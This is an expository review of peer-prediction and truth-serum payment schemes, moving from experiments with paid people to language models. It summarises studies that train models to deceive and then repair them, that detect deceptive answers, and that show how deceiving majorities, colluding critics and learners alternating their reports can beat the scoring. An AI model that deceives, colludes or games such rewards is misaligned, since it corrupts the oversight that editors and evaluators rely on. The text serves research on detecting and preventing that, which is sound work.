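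In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues turned peer prediction into a game about Halloween candy. The 1,988 players were workers recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In each round the computer chose one of two houses at random. One house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately received one candy from the chosen house and could then claim to have received either kind. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after every round. A group stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds, and each player earned $1 plus her average reward per round.

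Four versions of the game used payment rules of the kind Jurca and Faltings designed, and honesty was an equilibrium in each. In a fifth version, each person played alone and earned 90 cents a round regardless of what they claimed.

| Payment rule | Group size | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all always claim the same candy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Match one peer, with M&M's paying more** | 3 | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, and at most 5% ended in honesty |
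| **Match one peer, with equal pay for both** | 3 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, and under 4% in honesty |
| **Three peers, unanimity not an equilibrium** | 4 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% ended in a three-against-one equilibrium, and none in honesty |
| **Three peers, unanimity pays badly** | 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% ended with everyone claiming M&M's, and none in honesty |
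| **Flat pay** | 1 | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest in every round |

In the first version, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout and another third switched to doing so. Gao and colleagues then paid the same for matching on either candy, hoping that players who couldn't talk would fail to coordinate. Many groups coordinated on gummy bears instead. Gummy bears were slightly more common (55% of candies), and players said in the exit survey that they had noticed and used this. Critics that see flaws in one claim in five would have a much stronger hint to coordinate on "sound".

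Making unanimity less attractive stopped most groups from settling on it but did not make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin. Under the fourth, 26% were always claiming M&M's by the end, and the average player earned 57 cents a round, more than the 50 cents they would have earned from honest play.

Honesty should have been easier here than in the running example. Players could expect a peer to have the same candy 59% of the time if they received M&M's and 66% of the time if they received gummy bears, so honesty was an equilibrium even when the rule paid for plain agreement. In the running example, a critic that has seen a flaw expects a peer to share its view only 40% of the time.

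The comparison with flat pay has weaknesses, though. Players did no work to get their candy, so reporting it honestly took no effort. Those on flat pay also saw nobody else's claims, so the experiment changed what they saw as well as how they were paid. The other players met the same peers in every round, and Gao and colleagues suggest shuffling the groups in future tests. Kong and colleagues add that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real surveyor would have reason to.

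### Paying people to find things out

Editors pay critics mainly to read, but a flat fee gives them no financial reason to do so. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in a study that Lehmann reviews, directly tested how different kinds of pay affect effort. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of blue and yellow marbles the experimenters had chosen. They could guess immediately or first do an unpaid task that let them draw a marble from the chosen box. One group received a flat fee, another won money for guessing correctly, and a third made "peer bets".

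Peer betting extends the Bayesian market, an earlier scheme in which respondents buy or sell an asset whose value is the share of respondents who buy it. In the running example, the editor could offer critics this asset at 25 cents and count each purchase as an objection. A critic that has seen a flaw expects 40% of the others to object, so it buys, while one that has found nothing expects 15%, so it sells.

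People who bet on the right box did the most unpaid tasks, followed by the peer bettors and then those on flat pay. Participants who did more tasks also guessed more accurately. The experimenters fully explained the rewards and gave no hint that honesty paid, so this is better evidence for a payment rule than most surveys provide. However, the scheme handles only two possible answers, and a separate study of the Bayesian market by Baillon and other co-authors found no gain in honesty over flat pay. Lehmann has no explanation for the difference.

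Karger and co-authors (2021) gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people. They paid one group a flat fee, scored another against the outcomes, and scored a third by how closely its forecasts matched those of a team of superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. The third group was significantly more accurate than the flat-fee group. It was slightly less accurate than the group scored against outcomes, but the difference was not significant, and the two groups spent as much time and consulted as many sources as each other. But the superforecasters were scored against outcomes, so the participants had a reliable reference. For an editor, the study supports comparing critics with a trusted expert more than comparing them with one another.

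In *Swissnoise* (2014), Garcin and Faltings tested peer prediction on a public website for online polls. They compared it with prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event, and found that the two performed similarly.

### Telling people that honesty pays

Most surveys that use the Bayesian truth serum do not show respondents the formula. Prelec suggested assuring them instead that they will earn the most by being truthful. Frank and co-authors (2017) told respondents that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, that it would score their answers, and that the top third would each receive a 50-cent bonus. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it with the old psychology trick of connecting people to a fake lie detector. The message could work even if the researchers never calculated a score, so an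 increase in honesty may have nothing to do with the formula.

#### Where the truth was known

Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Respondents who had read a message of this kind claimed to recognise fewer invented names than respondents on flat pay. In some versions the researchers also paid a small sum for every name a respondent claimed to recognise. This made people on flat pay claim to recognise more invented names, but had almost no effect on people who had read the message.

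Another of their experiments compared hypothetical donations with real ones. People who were actually giving away their earnings donated 44% of them, while people who were only asked what they would give said 77%. With the message, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect when students voted on whether to fund a public good. Support was 40% when the donation was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical but came with the message. A warning about the tendency to exaggerate worked as well as the message, which changed only the answers of women and of inexperienced respondents.

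Shaw and co-authors (2011) found that people judged the quality of content more accurately after the truth-serum message than when they were paid by a proper scoring rule. Proper scoring rules have the stronger theoretical guarantee, so the advantage probably came from what the message led people to think about.

The experiment by Frank and co-authors separates the effect of the message from that of the formula even more clearly. Participants privately flipped coins and rolled dice, and earned more for reporting heads or high numbers. The experimenters couldn't see individual flips but knew that about half should be heads. The message reduced the excess of heads, and showing participants their running scores added little.

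The truth serum's formula gives people no reason to report a coin flip honestly. Someone who gets tails learns nothing about other people's coins and still expects half to land heads. If everyone is honest and forecasts 50%, both answers score zero. If some people lie, so that 55% report heads, but the average forecast stays at 50%, "heads" earns an information score of ln(0.55/0.50), or +0.095, and "tails" earns −0.105. The formula then rewards lying. Any honesty the experiment produced must have come from what people believed about the algorithm.

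The best evidence for the formula itself is an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec left out the message and showed respondents their scores after each question. Respondents claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on, which suggests they were learning from the scores.

#### Where nobody knew the truth

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices, including fraud. One group read that the truth serum "rewards truthful answers" and received a link to Prelec's paper. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers paid the rewards to charities on the respondents' behalf. This group admitted to the practices slightly more often than the control group, and a later replication by other researchers found similar results. In a survey about drunk driving and other offences, Loughran and co-authors (2014)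 found that respondents who read such a message reported a greater willingness to offend.

In both studies, the researchers assumed that more admissions meant more honesty. This is reasonable because people seldom invent misconduct, but the formula's assumptions don't hold. The formula requires a respondent's estimate of how common fraud is to depend only on a shared prior and her own conduct, but a psychologist also knows her colleagues. As Lehmann points out, the serum also makes honesty the best policy only if everyone else is honest, and John and co-authors expected some respondents to lie, since they asked how many offenders would admit to their conduct.

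Schoenegger (2023) asked people seven philosophical questions, and the message significantly changed the answers to four. That finding did not replicate in Schoenegger and Verheyen's *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the study's design before the researchers collected any data. Ostojic (2022), in *Understanding the key ingredients of the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explains that the design would also have separated the message's effect, if there had been one, from two by-products of the method, higher expected earnings and the extra task of predicting other people's answers.

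A second registered report, *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), found that people agreed less with socially undesirable statements when they were given the truth-serum message and a bonus, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. The study randomly assigned 877 people to three groups and asked them how far they agreed with the statements. Everyone received £1 and predicted the others' answers. Two groups also read the truth-serum message and could earn up to £1 more if their scores were in the top half. One of these groups received part of its bonus halfway through, to show that the researchers kept their promises, but this made no significant difference.

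The result doesn't prove that the message made people less honest, because the message could also have lowered average agreement by making them pay attention. Someone who ticks boxes at random agrees with undesirable statements about half the time, probably more often than most people honestly would. Neville and Williams left out attention checks because they wanted the serum to deal with careless answers too, so the averages can't separate careful respondents from dishonest ones.

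Prelec's proof assumes that people want the highest average score, but a bonus for the top half or top third rewards a high rank. A respondent who expects to fall just short of the cutoff may have a better chance of winning the bonus with an answer whose score varies more, even if its average is lower.

The message that honest answers score best can also be false. Zhou and co-authors (2019) used the truth serum to score experts' forecasts of energy prices. For Australian oil prices, forecasts of an 11–25% rise and of a rise above 50% earned high positive scores, but a forecast of a 26–50% rise earned a negative one. An expert who believed the middle forecast would have scored higher by reporting either of the other two. Lehmann warns that respondents who discover such cases may stop trusting researchers' instructions.

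### Reviewing and grading

Carvalho and colleagues believed their peer-review experiments were the first to test payments for honest reviews. Their rule compares the reviews from each pair of reviewers and rewards agreement. The rewarded reviewers wrote more accurate reviews than reviewers with no direct incentive, as the researchers' model predicted.

They also used the scores to combine reviews, giving each reviewer more influence over colleagues whose opinions were close to her own. The combined review was consistently more accurate than a simple average. This weighting suits reviewers who make independent errors, as the model assumes. If most reviewers missed the same flaw, the one who saw it would get the least influence.

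In another test, Huang and Fu (2013) told some workers that their pay depended on how closely they matched other workers' answers, and others that it depended on how closely they matched answers known to be correct. Carvalho and colleagues report that the first group was more accurate. Theory predicts the opposite, so the wording may again have mattered more than the incentive.

Radanovic and co-authors (2016) used a version of the Peer Truth Serum for student grading in a real class and found a small but significant improvement in grade quality. They explained to the students the basic features of the payments, but Lehmann doubts that the students understood the mechanism itself. In the same year, Shnayder and colleagues knew of no systematic study of peer prediction in large online courses.

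Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, used three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX to simulate the payments students would have received under various rules. They compared how much the payments varied, how strongly the payments encouraged effort, and what happened when students coordinated on signals that carried little information. Such simulations can show whether a payment scheme would be fair, but not how students would have graded if they had known about it.

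An editor might also use the scores to choose which critics to listen to, without paying anyone. Wang and co-authors (2021) tested this on past forecasting contests whose outcomes were known. They scored the forecasters by five peer-prediction rules, including Correlated Agreement and the determinant rule, and combined the forecasts of the top 10%. All five rules slightly improved accuracy on many of the datasets, by similar amounts. The rules could therefore identify good forecasters without using the outcomes, at least among people who had no reason to inflate these scores.

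### Choosing an answer from the replies

Even if every critic is honest, the editor has to decide what their verdicts imply about the claim. Majority voting fails when only a minority can see the flaw. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) describes the calculation for two possible answers, then adapts it to software classifiers. The editor averages the critics' forecasts of the share of people who will give an answer, and accepts that answer if its actual share is higher.

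Suppose critics catch only 30% of flaws, as the worst system in Litvak's comparison did, and wrongly object to 5% of sound claims. One claim in five is flawed. A critic that has seen a flaw forecasts that 20% of critics will object, and a critic that has seen none forecasts about 9%. If the claim is flawed, 30% object, which is more than the average forecast of about 12%, so the rule selects "flawed" even though 70% of critics said "sound". If the claim is sound, 5% object, which is less than the average forecast of about 9%, so the rule selects "sound". With enough critics that err independently, the rule gets every claim right, while a majority vote misses every flaw.

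The rule has done less well with real respondents. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found that it was right more often than majority voting and confidence-weighted voting, across several subjects and groups of people. Wilkening and co-authors (2022) replicated those results, but in their own study the rule was not significantly better than either alternative. In three further studies by Rutchick and co-authors (2020), it did little better than simpler methods, but the respondents barely beat random guessing, so they had little knowledge to combine. Lehmann also notes that the 2017 paper did not compare the rule with the best existing ways of combining forecasts.

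When many people have read the same source, a simple average of their answers counts that source many times. Palley and Soll (2019) used forecasts of others' answers to correct for this. The correction produced a small but significant improvement when participants predicted a coin's bias from flips that some of them had seen in common. The gain was smaller for grocery prices, and for college basketball games the correction cut the error by only about 1%.

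A newer method uses more of what people know. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, ask everyone for a probability, and ask a few people to forecast the crowd's average probability as well. In the running example, a critic that has seen a flaw believes there is a 60% chance that the claim is flawed, and expects an average answer of 30%. A critic that has seen none believes 10% and expects 17.5%. The editor writes x for the average answer if the claim is flawed and y for the average if it is sound, and solves two equations:

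0.6x + 0.4y = 0.30 and 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.175.

The solution is x = 0.40 and y = 0.15. If the crowd's actual average is closer to 40% than to 15%, she concludes that the claim is flawed. She needs these forecasts from only two critics and doesn't need to know how often claims are flawed or how accurate the critics are.

The method also works with more than two possible answers, where the surprisingly popular rule has no general guarantee. In an experiment on forecasting the price ranges of NFTs (tradable digital tokens), it did better than both majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule. But the proof requires most people's information to be nearly independent once the truth is fixed, and according to the paper, the method does not suit cases where everyone relies on the same few unreliable sources. The surprisingly popular rule is also vulnerable to shared mistakes. In the earlier example,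 where 30% of respondents run one model that misreads a sound claim, the rule would choose "flawed".

### From paid people to trained models

The surveys that relied on telling people that honesty pays are weak evidence about models trained on a score, because training changes a model according to the score it receives, whatever it has been told. More relevant evidence comes from people who responded to the payments themselves, as in the candy game, the peer bets and the experiment in which Weaver and Prelec showed only scores.

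People also had little time to find the most profitable strategies. Players in the candy game had 20 or 30 rounds, and few groups found the three-against-one equilibrium that would have paid three of them the maximum. A model can train on far more rounds, so it might learn to exploit a rule that people found too complicated. The studies of past forecasts have a similar limitation, because nobody was trying to raise the scores that Wang and co-authors calculated afterwards.

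Lehmann cites a theoretical result by Feng and co-authors (2022) that Correlated Agreement still has a truthful equilibrium when respondents learn from their rewards. Every peer-prediction version of the candy game also had a truthful equilibrium, but at most one group in twenty ended up in it.

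## Experiments with language models that predict each other's answers

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen trained a language model to answer questions falsely, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by a peer-prediction score. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the scoring did not use correct answers as a reference. The scores came from a predictor model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the model being trained.

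### How the score works

The slides for the conference talk on *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* start with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four. The obvious answer is three, the ratio of the radii, but this misses the extra turn that comes from travelling around the larger circle. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that other people will say three, but someone who says three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four. An outsider who can't do the mathematics could therefore ask everyone to predict everyone else's answers, and trust whoever predicts best.

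This stops working once people want to look like experts. If the outsider rewards them both for predicting others and for being hard to predict, their best strategy is to predict honestly and answer the puzzle at random. Qiu and his co-authors therefore ask participants only for answers and have a separate model make the predictions. Their method extends Schoenebeck and Yu's rule, which uses a source, a target and a predictor, from three agents to any number.

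For each question, every participant takes a turn as the source, with each of the others as the target. As before, the source earns the amount by which its answer improves the predictor's logarithmic score.

The answers are free text, so the predictor can't list every possible one. Qiu and colleagues instead show it a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions without seeing each other's work. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with Alice's answer, and asks for Bob's. They measure the probability the predictor assigns to Bob's actual answer, word for word, then repeat the measurement with Alice removed from the prompt. The difference is Alice's score. Each answer includes the written reasoning, which is much longer than the final answer and so has more influence on the score. If two models argue in similar ways,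 their answers will probably help predict each other, even if their conclusions differ.

The puzzle's asymmetry disappears with a separate predictor. If the predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another, Alice's answer helps predict Bob's exactly as much as Bob's helps predict Alice's. In the running example, when two critics disagree, each loses 0.288, whichever of them saw the flaw. Two participants would therefore always tie. With three or more participants whose errors are independent, the more accurate of any two scores higher because its answers are more closely related to those of the remaining participants.

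Even so, Qiu and colleagues report that the score often separates an honest model from a deceptive one when there are only two models, which their theory can't explain. The gap in scores may come from inconsistencies in the predictor, or from the printed algorithm pairing each answer with itself, which the proofs leave out. An answer always helps to predict itself, and it helps most when it was improbable beforehand.

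A participant also earns nothing for knowledge that no other participant's answer reflects. This matters for an editor because the most valuable critic may be the only one able to see a flaw. The slides propose using a large and diverse group, so that no participant can be sure she is the only one who knows something. They propose the same remedy for collusion, and describe both uses as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

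### Two theorems about honest answers

The first theorem assumes that the participants and the predictor share a prior. Each participant has a private answer, which it may report as it is or alter by some fixed rule, such as saying C whenever it believes B. If everyone else is honest, a participant that alters its answers lowers its expected reward by the amount that the altered answers worsen the predictor's forecasts. This amount is never negative, so honesty by everyone is an equilibrium. By the data-processing inequality, no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward.

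The guarantee allows ties, because relabelling leaves every payment the same if the predictor adjusts to it, as it does under the multi-task rules.

Models trained on different data don't share a prior, and Qiu and colleagues regard this as the biggest barrier to practical use. Their second theorem requires only that the priors of participants and predictors be independent draws from the same population. With enough of both, honesty is an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by departing from it alone. This holds with probability 1 − δ if the number of participants and the number of predictors are each at least

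16 × (I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ].

Here I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can affect the probability of another's, L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer, and |A| is the number of possible answers. The theorem also needs a slightly different score, which averages the predictors' probabilities before taking logarithms.

The required numbers of participants and predictors are large. If a question has four options and nobody gives any option a probability below 1%, I₀ and L₀ can each be as high as ln 97, or about 4.6. Limiting ε to 0.1 with 95% confidence then takes about 7,500 participants and as many predictors, and 0.1 is more than three times what honest critics earn in the running example. The proof in the appendix refers to the same condition with ε² in place of ε, as is usual for averaging arguments of this kind, which would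 make the required numbers several times larger. For free text of up to a thousand characters, the logarithm alone grows from about 5 to about 5,000.

None of the experiments comes close to meeting these conditions. Most use two to six participants and a single predictor, which is usually a much smaller model and so hardly a draw from the same population. The theorem gives a reason to expect larger and more varied groups to do better, but only experiments can show whether the method works with four models.

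### Why the predictor has to be honest

Qiu and colleagues assume that the predictor is honest, though it may know very little. A dishonest predictor could raise any participant's score by understating the probability it gives before seeing that participant's answer, or overstating the one it gives afterwards. Schoenebeck and Yu's payment to the predictor discourages this, but the experiments did not use it. Small models worked well as predictors, and Qiu and colleagues cite evidence that weaker models tend not to deceive.

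Their procedure also leaves the predictor little room to lie, because they take the probabilities directly from the model's calculations instead of asking it for a forecast. Inaccurate forecasts are a more likely problem. Both theorems assume that the predictor forecasts as well as its prior allows, and no one has shown that a model with 135 million parameters does.

Rewarding the predictor would create another problem, because its reward is highest when the answers are easy to predict. In the running example, the predictor averages −0.973 and each source averages 0.028 when critics are honest, and both average 0 when critics always say "sound". If one developer trained the critics and the predictor on their combined rewards, always saying "sound" would score much higher than honesty.

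Schoenebeck and Yu avoided this by multiplying the second term of the source's payment by three. The source and the predictor together then receive twice the mutual information, which is 0.055 for honest critics and 0 for silent ones. Qiu and colleagues removed the multiplier to make the scores more stable, and acknowledge that honesty no longer guarantees the highest total payment. Their first theorem nevertheless states that every agent receives its highest payment in the honest equilibrium. The proof covers only the participants, and the claim is false for the predictor in the running example. This does no harm while the predictor stays fixed, but the slides list training all three roles together as future work.

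### Training a model to stop deceiving

Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, as participants in the training experiment. They told one copy to answer every question deceptively. The 37,079 questions came from public benchmarks and covered 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. Qiu and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions to require free-text answers, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

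They fine-tuned Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers to create a model that needed repair. They then scored the participants' answers with SmolLM, the 135-million-parameter predictor, and paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. They trained the fine-tuned Llama on those pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the rejected one.

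For comparison, they replaced the peer-prediction score with a judge model's rating of each answer from 1 to 10. Peer prediction with the tiny predictor restored more accuracy than either a judge of the same size or one with 7 billion parameters. The comparison matters because three of the four participants were honest, so even a poor ranking would often have preferred an honest answer.

The honest majority also limits what the result can show. The damaged model learned to answer more like undamaged copies of itself, and those copies already had the accuracy it recovered. When Qiu and colleagues gave the same training to an ordinary Llama, the model changed little. Training on the score therefore removed a fault that three of the four participants didn't have, but there is no sign that it taught a model anything its peers didn't know. If an editor's critics all miss the same flaws, this experiment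 gives no reason to expect such training to help them find those flaws.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method is robust against optimisation pressure, meaning that a model can't easily learn to raise its score without answering better. Their experiment tests this only weakly, because they computed all the scores before training began. The model learned from a fixed set of pairs, so it couldn't try out answers and keep those that scored well, as a model trained on live scores could.

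One check suggests that the training did more than exploit the quirks of a single predictor. With a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as the predictor instead, models trained on peer prediction still scored higher than the baseline, and a deceptively trained model scored lower.

### Judging models much larger than the predictor

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the score could be used to evaluate models without training them. Among honest participants with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, larger models tended to score higher when the predictor had 7 billion. The paper's most surprising claim is that the score separated honest from deceptive answers better as the participants grew larger relative to the predictor.

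In these tests, all the participants in a group ran the same model, and some were told to give false but extremely convincing answers. The researchers used another prompt to remove any passage that admitted the falsehood, then measured how well a participant's score predicted whether it had been honest. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the predictors had between 135 million and 7 billion.

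Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times their size, because convincing lies earned higher grades than honest answers. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the predictor. Of these pairings, only the 27-billion-parameter model with the smallest predictor had a gap that wide. The 405-billion-parameter model appeared only in the comparison of honest models, so the experiments did not test a deceiver of that size.

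Adding participants made the scores better at identifying deception, and adding predictors usually did as well. Groups of predictors tended to beat their best single member as long as smaller predictors counted for more, and weighting each in inverse proportion to its size worked best.

#### The juror and the informant

Qiu and colleagues explain the size effect with a courtroom analogy. The predictor is like a juror trying to work out what a defendant will say, with the help of an informant. A juror as capable as the defendant can largely work out the answer alone, so the informant's testimony changes the prediction little. A much weaker juror has to rely on the testimony, so honest testimony makes the prediction much better and false testimony makes it much worse, which widens the gap between the scores of honest and deceptive informants.

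In theory, a source earns less when the predictor has also read the claim, which accounts for scores that shrink towards zero as the predictor improves. The theory does not explain why larger predictors in these experiments sometimes rewarded wrong answers over right ones, since an ideal predictor would never do that, however much it knew.

#### Is it just similarity to the majority?

A simpler explanation would be that honest copies of one model give similar answers, and the score rewards answers that resemble most of the group's. Qiu and colleagues tested this with six participants, one honest and one deceptive from each of three model families. The honest participants were not a majority and did not share an origin, but the score still worked better with smaller predictors.

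They also tested a model that nobody had instructed to deceive. Wen and co-authors had trained it on human ratings in 2024, and it had learned to mislead its raters as a side effect. The pattern was the same, with the version of the model from before that training as the honest participant. This case is closer to the danger an editor faces, since a critic trained to please readers could learn to write objections that merely sound right.

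### Results that cut the other way

An editor cares about correctness as well as honesty. In a further test with four participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured how closely the scores tracked whether each answer was correct. The table gives the correlations for predictors or judges of different sizes and for a baseline that measures the answers' consistency.

| Method | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
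|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peer prediction** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| **Consistency** | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| **Model as judge** | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones on average. Peer prediction beat the judge at the three smallest sizes and lost at the three largest, and the largest judge did better than peer prediction with any predictor. These results support using a competent judge when one exists and peer prediction otherwise.

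Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, which they say gives low values even when the score separates the labels perfectly. This is only a partial explanation. If scores followed a bell curve and half the answers were correct, perfect separation would give a correlation of about 0.8, so the score would need extreme outliers to bring it down to 0.2. The effect also could not make a good score's correlation negative.

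They prefer a comparison of averages, in which each data point is one model's mean score and mean accuracy in one subject. The correlation rises to 0.50 in this comparison, but it varies greatly between subjects.

| Subject | Correlation between mean score and mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Biology** | 0.82 |
| **Mathematics** | 0.80 |
| **Physics** | 0.75 |
| **Humanities** | 0.02 |
| **General knowledge** | −0.56 |

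The correlation was 0.66 across all scientific and technical subjects and 0.33 across the rest. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models disagree less in their priors about technical subjects, which would make the constant L₀ in their second theorem smaller, but they leave this for future research. Averages over hundreds of questions can show an editor that one critic is better than another at mathematics, but they can't show whether a particular objection is right, which she also needs to know.

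#### Size is not the only thing that matters

Another test measured how often an honest participant outscored a deceptive copy of itself, for each of 36 combinations of predictor and participant. The honest copy won 73% of the time on average when the predictor was smaller than the participants, and 65% when it was the same size or larger, compared with 50% by chance. The overall direction of these results agrees with the paper's claim.

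The exceptions are large, though. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two largest predictors, had the best average, 74%. It also had the best single result, 81%, with participants about a fifth of its size. Mistral, the other predictor with 7 billion parameters, averaged 62%. The worst result was 44%, when Qwen2.5-3B predicted the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, so the predictor rewarded deception even though it was less than half the participants' size. The choice of predictor seems to matter at least as much as its size.

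An editor can't know in advance which predictor will work, so Qiu and colleagues advise testing several on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best, as they did. The method therefore needs some ground truth, though much less than checking every answer would. The test questions should probably come from the field in which the editor wants critics judged, since the correlation changes sign between subjects.

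The method also takes more compute than a judge. For 37,000 questions, with two participants of 8 billion parameters each and a predictor of 7 billion, Qiu and colleagues estimate 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, or about two to eight seconds a question. They estimate 10 to 30 hours for a judge grading one such participant. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of participants, so the large groups that the second theorem calls for would take a great deal of compute.

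### Groups with more than one deceiver

All these results depend on the other models in the group. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B in which one, two or three copies had instructions to deceive.

With Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model as the predictor, the honest participants outscored a single deceiver in a group of four. When two or three of the four were deceivers, the deceivers scored higher, so training critics on these scores would teach them to deceive. The limit at half the group resembles the one Jurca and Faltings proved for payment rules, though here it comes from the behaviour of one particular predictor.

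A predictor with 360 million parameters did better. Honest participants still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, and the results were mixed only with three deceivers. Qiu and colleagues also calculated what each participant would have scored if it alone had switched between honesty and deception. By this measure, honesty was the better choice overall in every group, including those with three deceivers. This comparison matters for incentives because a participant in training can change its own answers but not those of its peers.

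These groups are a mild test of collusion, because the deceivers never agreed on what to say. Two honest copies of a model are easier to predict because they will often reach the same answer, while two deceivers can choose different false ones. A real coalition would remove that advantage by agreeing on one false answer. The deceivers were copies of the same model, so some of their lies probably matched, but how many is unknown.

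Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone, leaving collusion as an open problem. They suggest looking for guarantees like those of Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of systems that keep working when some components send false messages. Such guarantees usually require the faulty components to be a minority. Four critics from one developer may not meet that requirement, because training that makes one deceptive may do the same to the others.

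### Other ways of comparing models

Related papers use different mechanisms and don't repeat these experiments. The Peer Elicitation Games of Chen and colleagues use the determinant payment and don't train the models. One model generates an answer, and several others, each from a different base model, judge it and are rewarded according to how their judgements relate. The judges adjust their reporting strategies from round to round, and the theory guarantees that each judge's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. Mytsyk and colleagues, who cite Qiu's paper, use the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward.

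*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for critics that have to reduce a long review to a ranking of several papers. Existing mechanisms give them no reason to do this honestly. The rule rewards a critic according to how well its ranking agrees with that of one randomly chosen peer. The reward is the number of pairs of papers that both critics put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one critic ranks three papers A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each receives a reward of one third.

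The proof covers a broad class of models of how people rank things. One of them, the Thurstone model, assumes that each item has a true quality, which every judge observes with some random error. Under such models, an honest ranking is at least as likely as any other to reach any given payment, so honesty is best even for a critic that dislikes risk. However, the standard Thurstone model assumes that judges' errors are independent, which may not hold for language models with similar training.

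*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) replaces the peer's answer with another attempt at the task by the same model. The score rises when attempts at the same task agree more often than attempts at different tasks. The method needs no correct answers or probability estimates, but somebody has to define what counts as agreement between two attempts. If the definition ignores a distinction that matters, such as the one between a serious error and a minor one, the score can't reward the model for making that distinction.

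Repeated attempts by one model have the same weakness as copies of a model, because a critic that misreads a step the same way every time still agrees with itself. The critic could also raise its score by making its answers less random, without reading more carefully.

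## Experiments using truth-serum scores as rewards for language models

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium does not explain how critics become honest. A model starts training with its existing habits and shifts towards the reports that have just scored well, while its peers may be changing too. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by computing every score before training began, but other experimenters have let models learn from scores computed during training.

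### When critics learn from their pay

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) models two critics that judge one claim after another and learn as they go. On each claim, a critic picks one of four strategies: report its signal, report the opposite, say "flawed" regardless of its signal, or say "sound" regardless of its signal. Critics are paid under the two-answer version of Correlated Agreement, in which a critic gains a dollar if its report matches its peer's report on the same claim and loses a dollar if it matches the peer's report on the previous claim.

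A learner's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best single strategy would have earned over the same claims. A learner has no regret if the average gap shrinks to zero. Feng and colleagues prove that, for any reward rule that uses a fixed number of past claims, two learners can have no regret and still never settle on honest reporting.

The critics in the running example could both say "flawed" on odd-numbered claims and "sound" on even-numbered ones. They would always match each other on the current claim and never match the peer's previous report, so each would earn a dollar a claim, while honest critics earn 8 cents. Neither would have any regret, because all four fixed strategies average zero against a peer that alternates. If the editor drew the comparison claim at random, the pay would fall to 50 cents, but using a claim's place in the queue would still take less effort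 than reading the claim and pay more.

The positive result covers learners that choose among the four strategies only by what each would have earned so far. Such a learner has no initial preference, never favours a strategy with a lower total, and settles on one strategy if that strategy's lead grows large enough. Under Correlated Agreement, two learners of this kind end up either both honest or both reporting the opposite of what they see. The more often one learner is honest, the more the other earns by being honest. The same is true of reversal, and neither outcome has an advantage from a neutral start. A language model usually begins by reporting its actual judgment, which gives honesty an advantage.

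The theorem requires each kind of agreement to be more common than either kind of disagreement. The running example breaks this condition because both critics see a flaw in 8% of claims, while critic A alone sees one in 12%. As stated, the theorem does not cover critics that look for rare flaws. The learners also receive, after every claim, the score that each of the four strategies would have earned. A model in training receives scores only for the answers it gave, and it can try far more than four strategies, including reporting the length of the abstract.

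### A crowd made from one model

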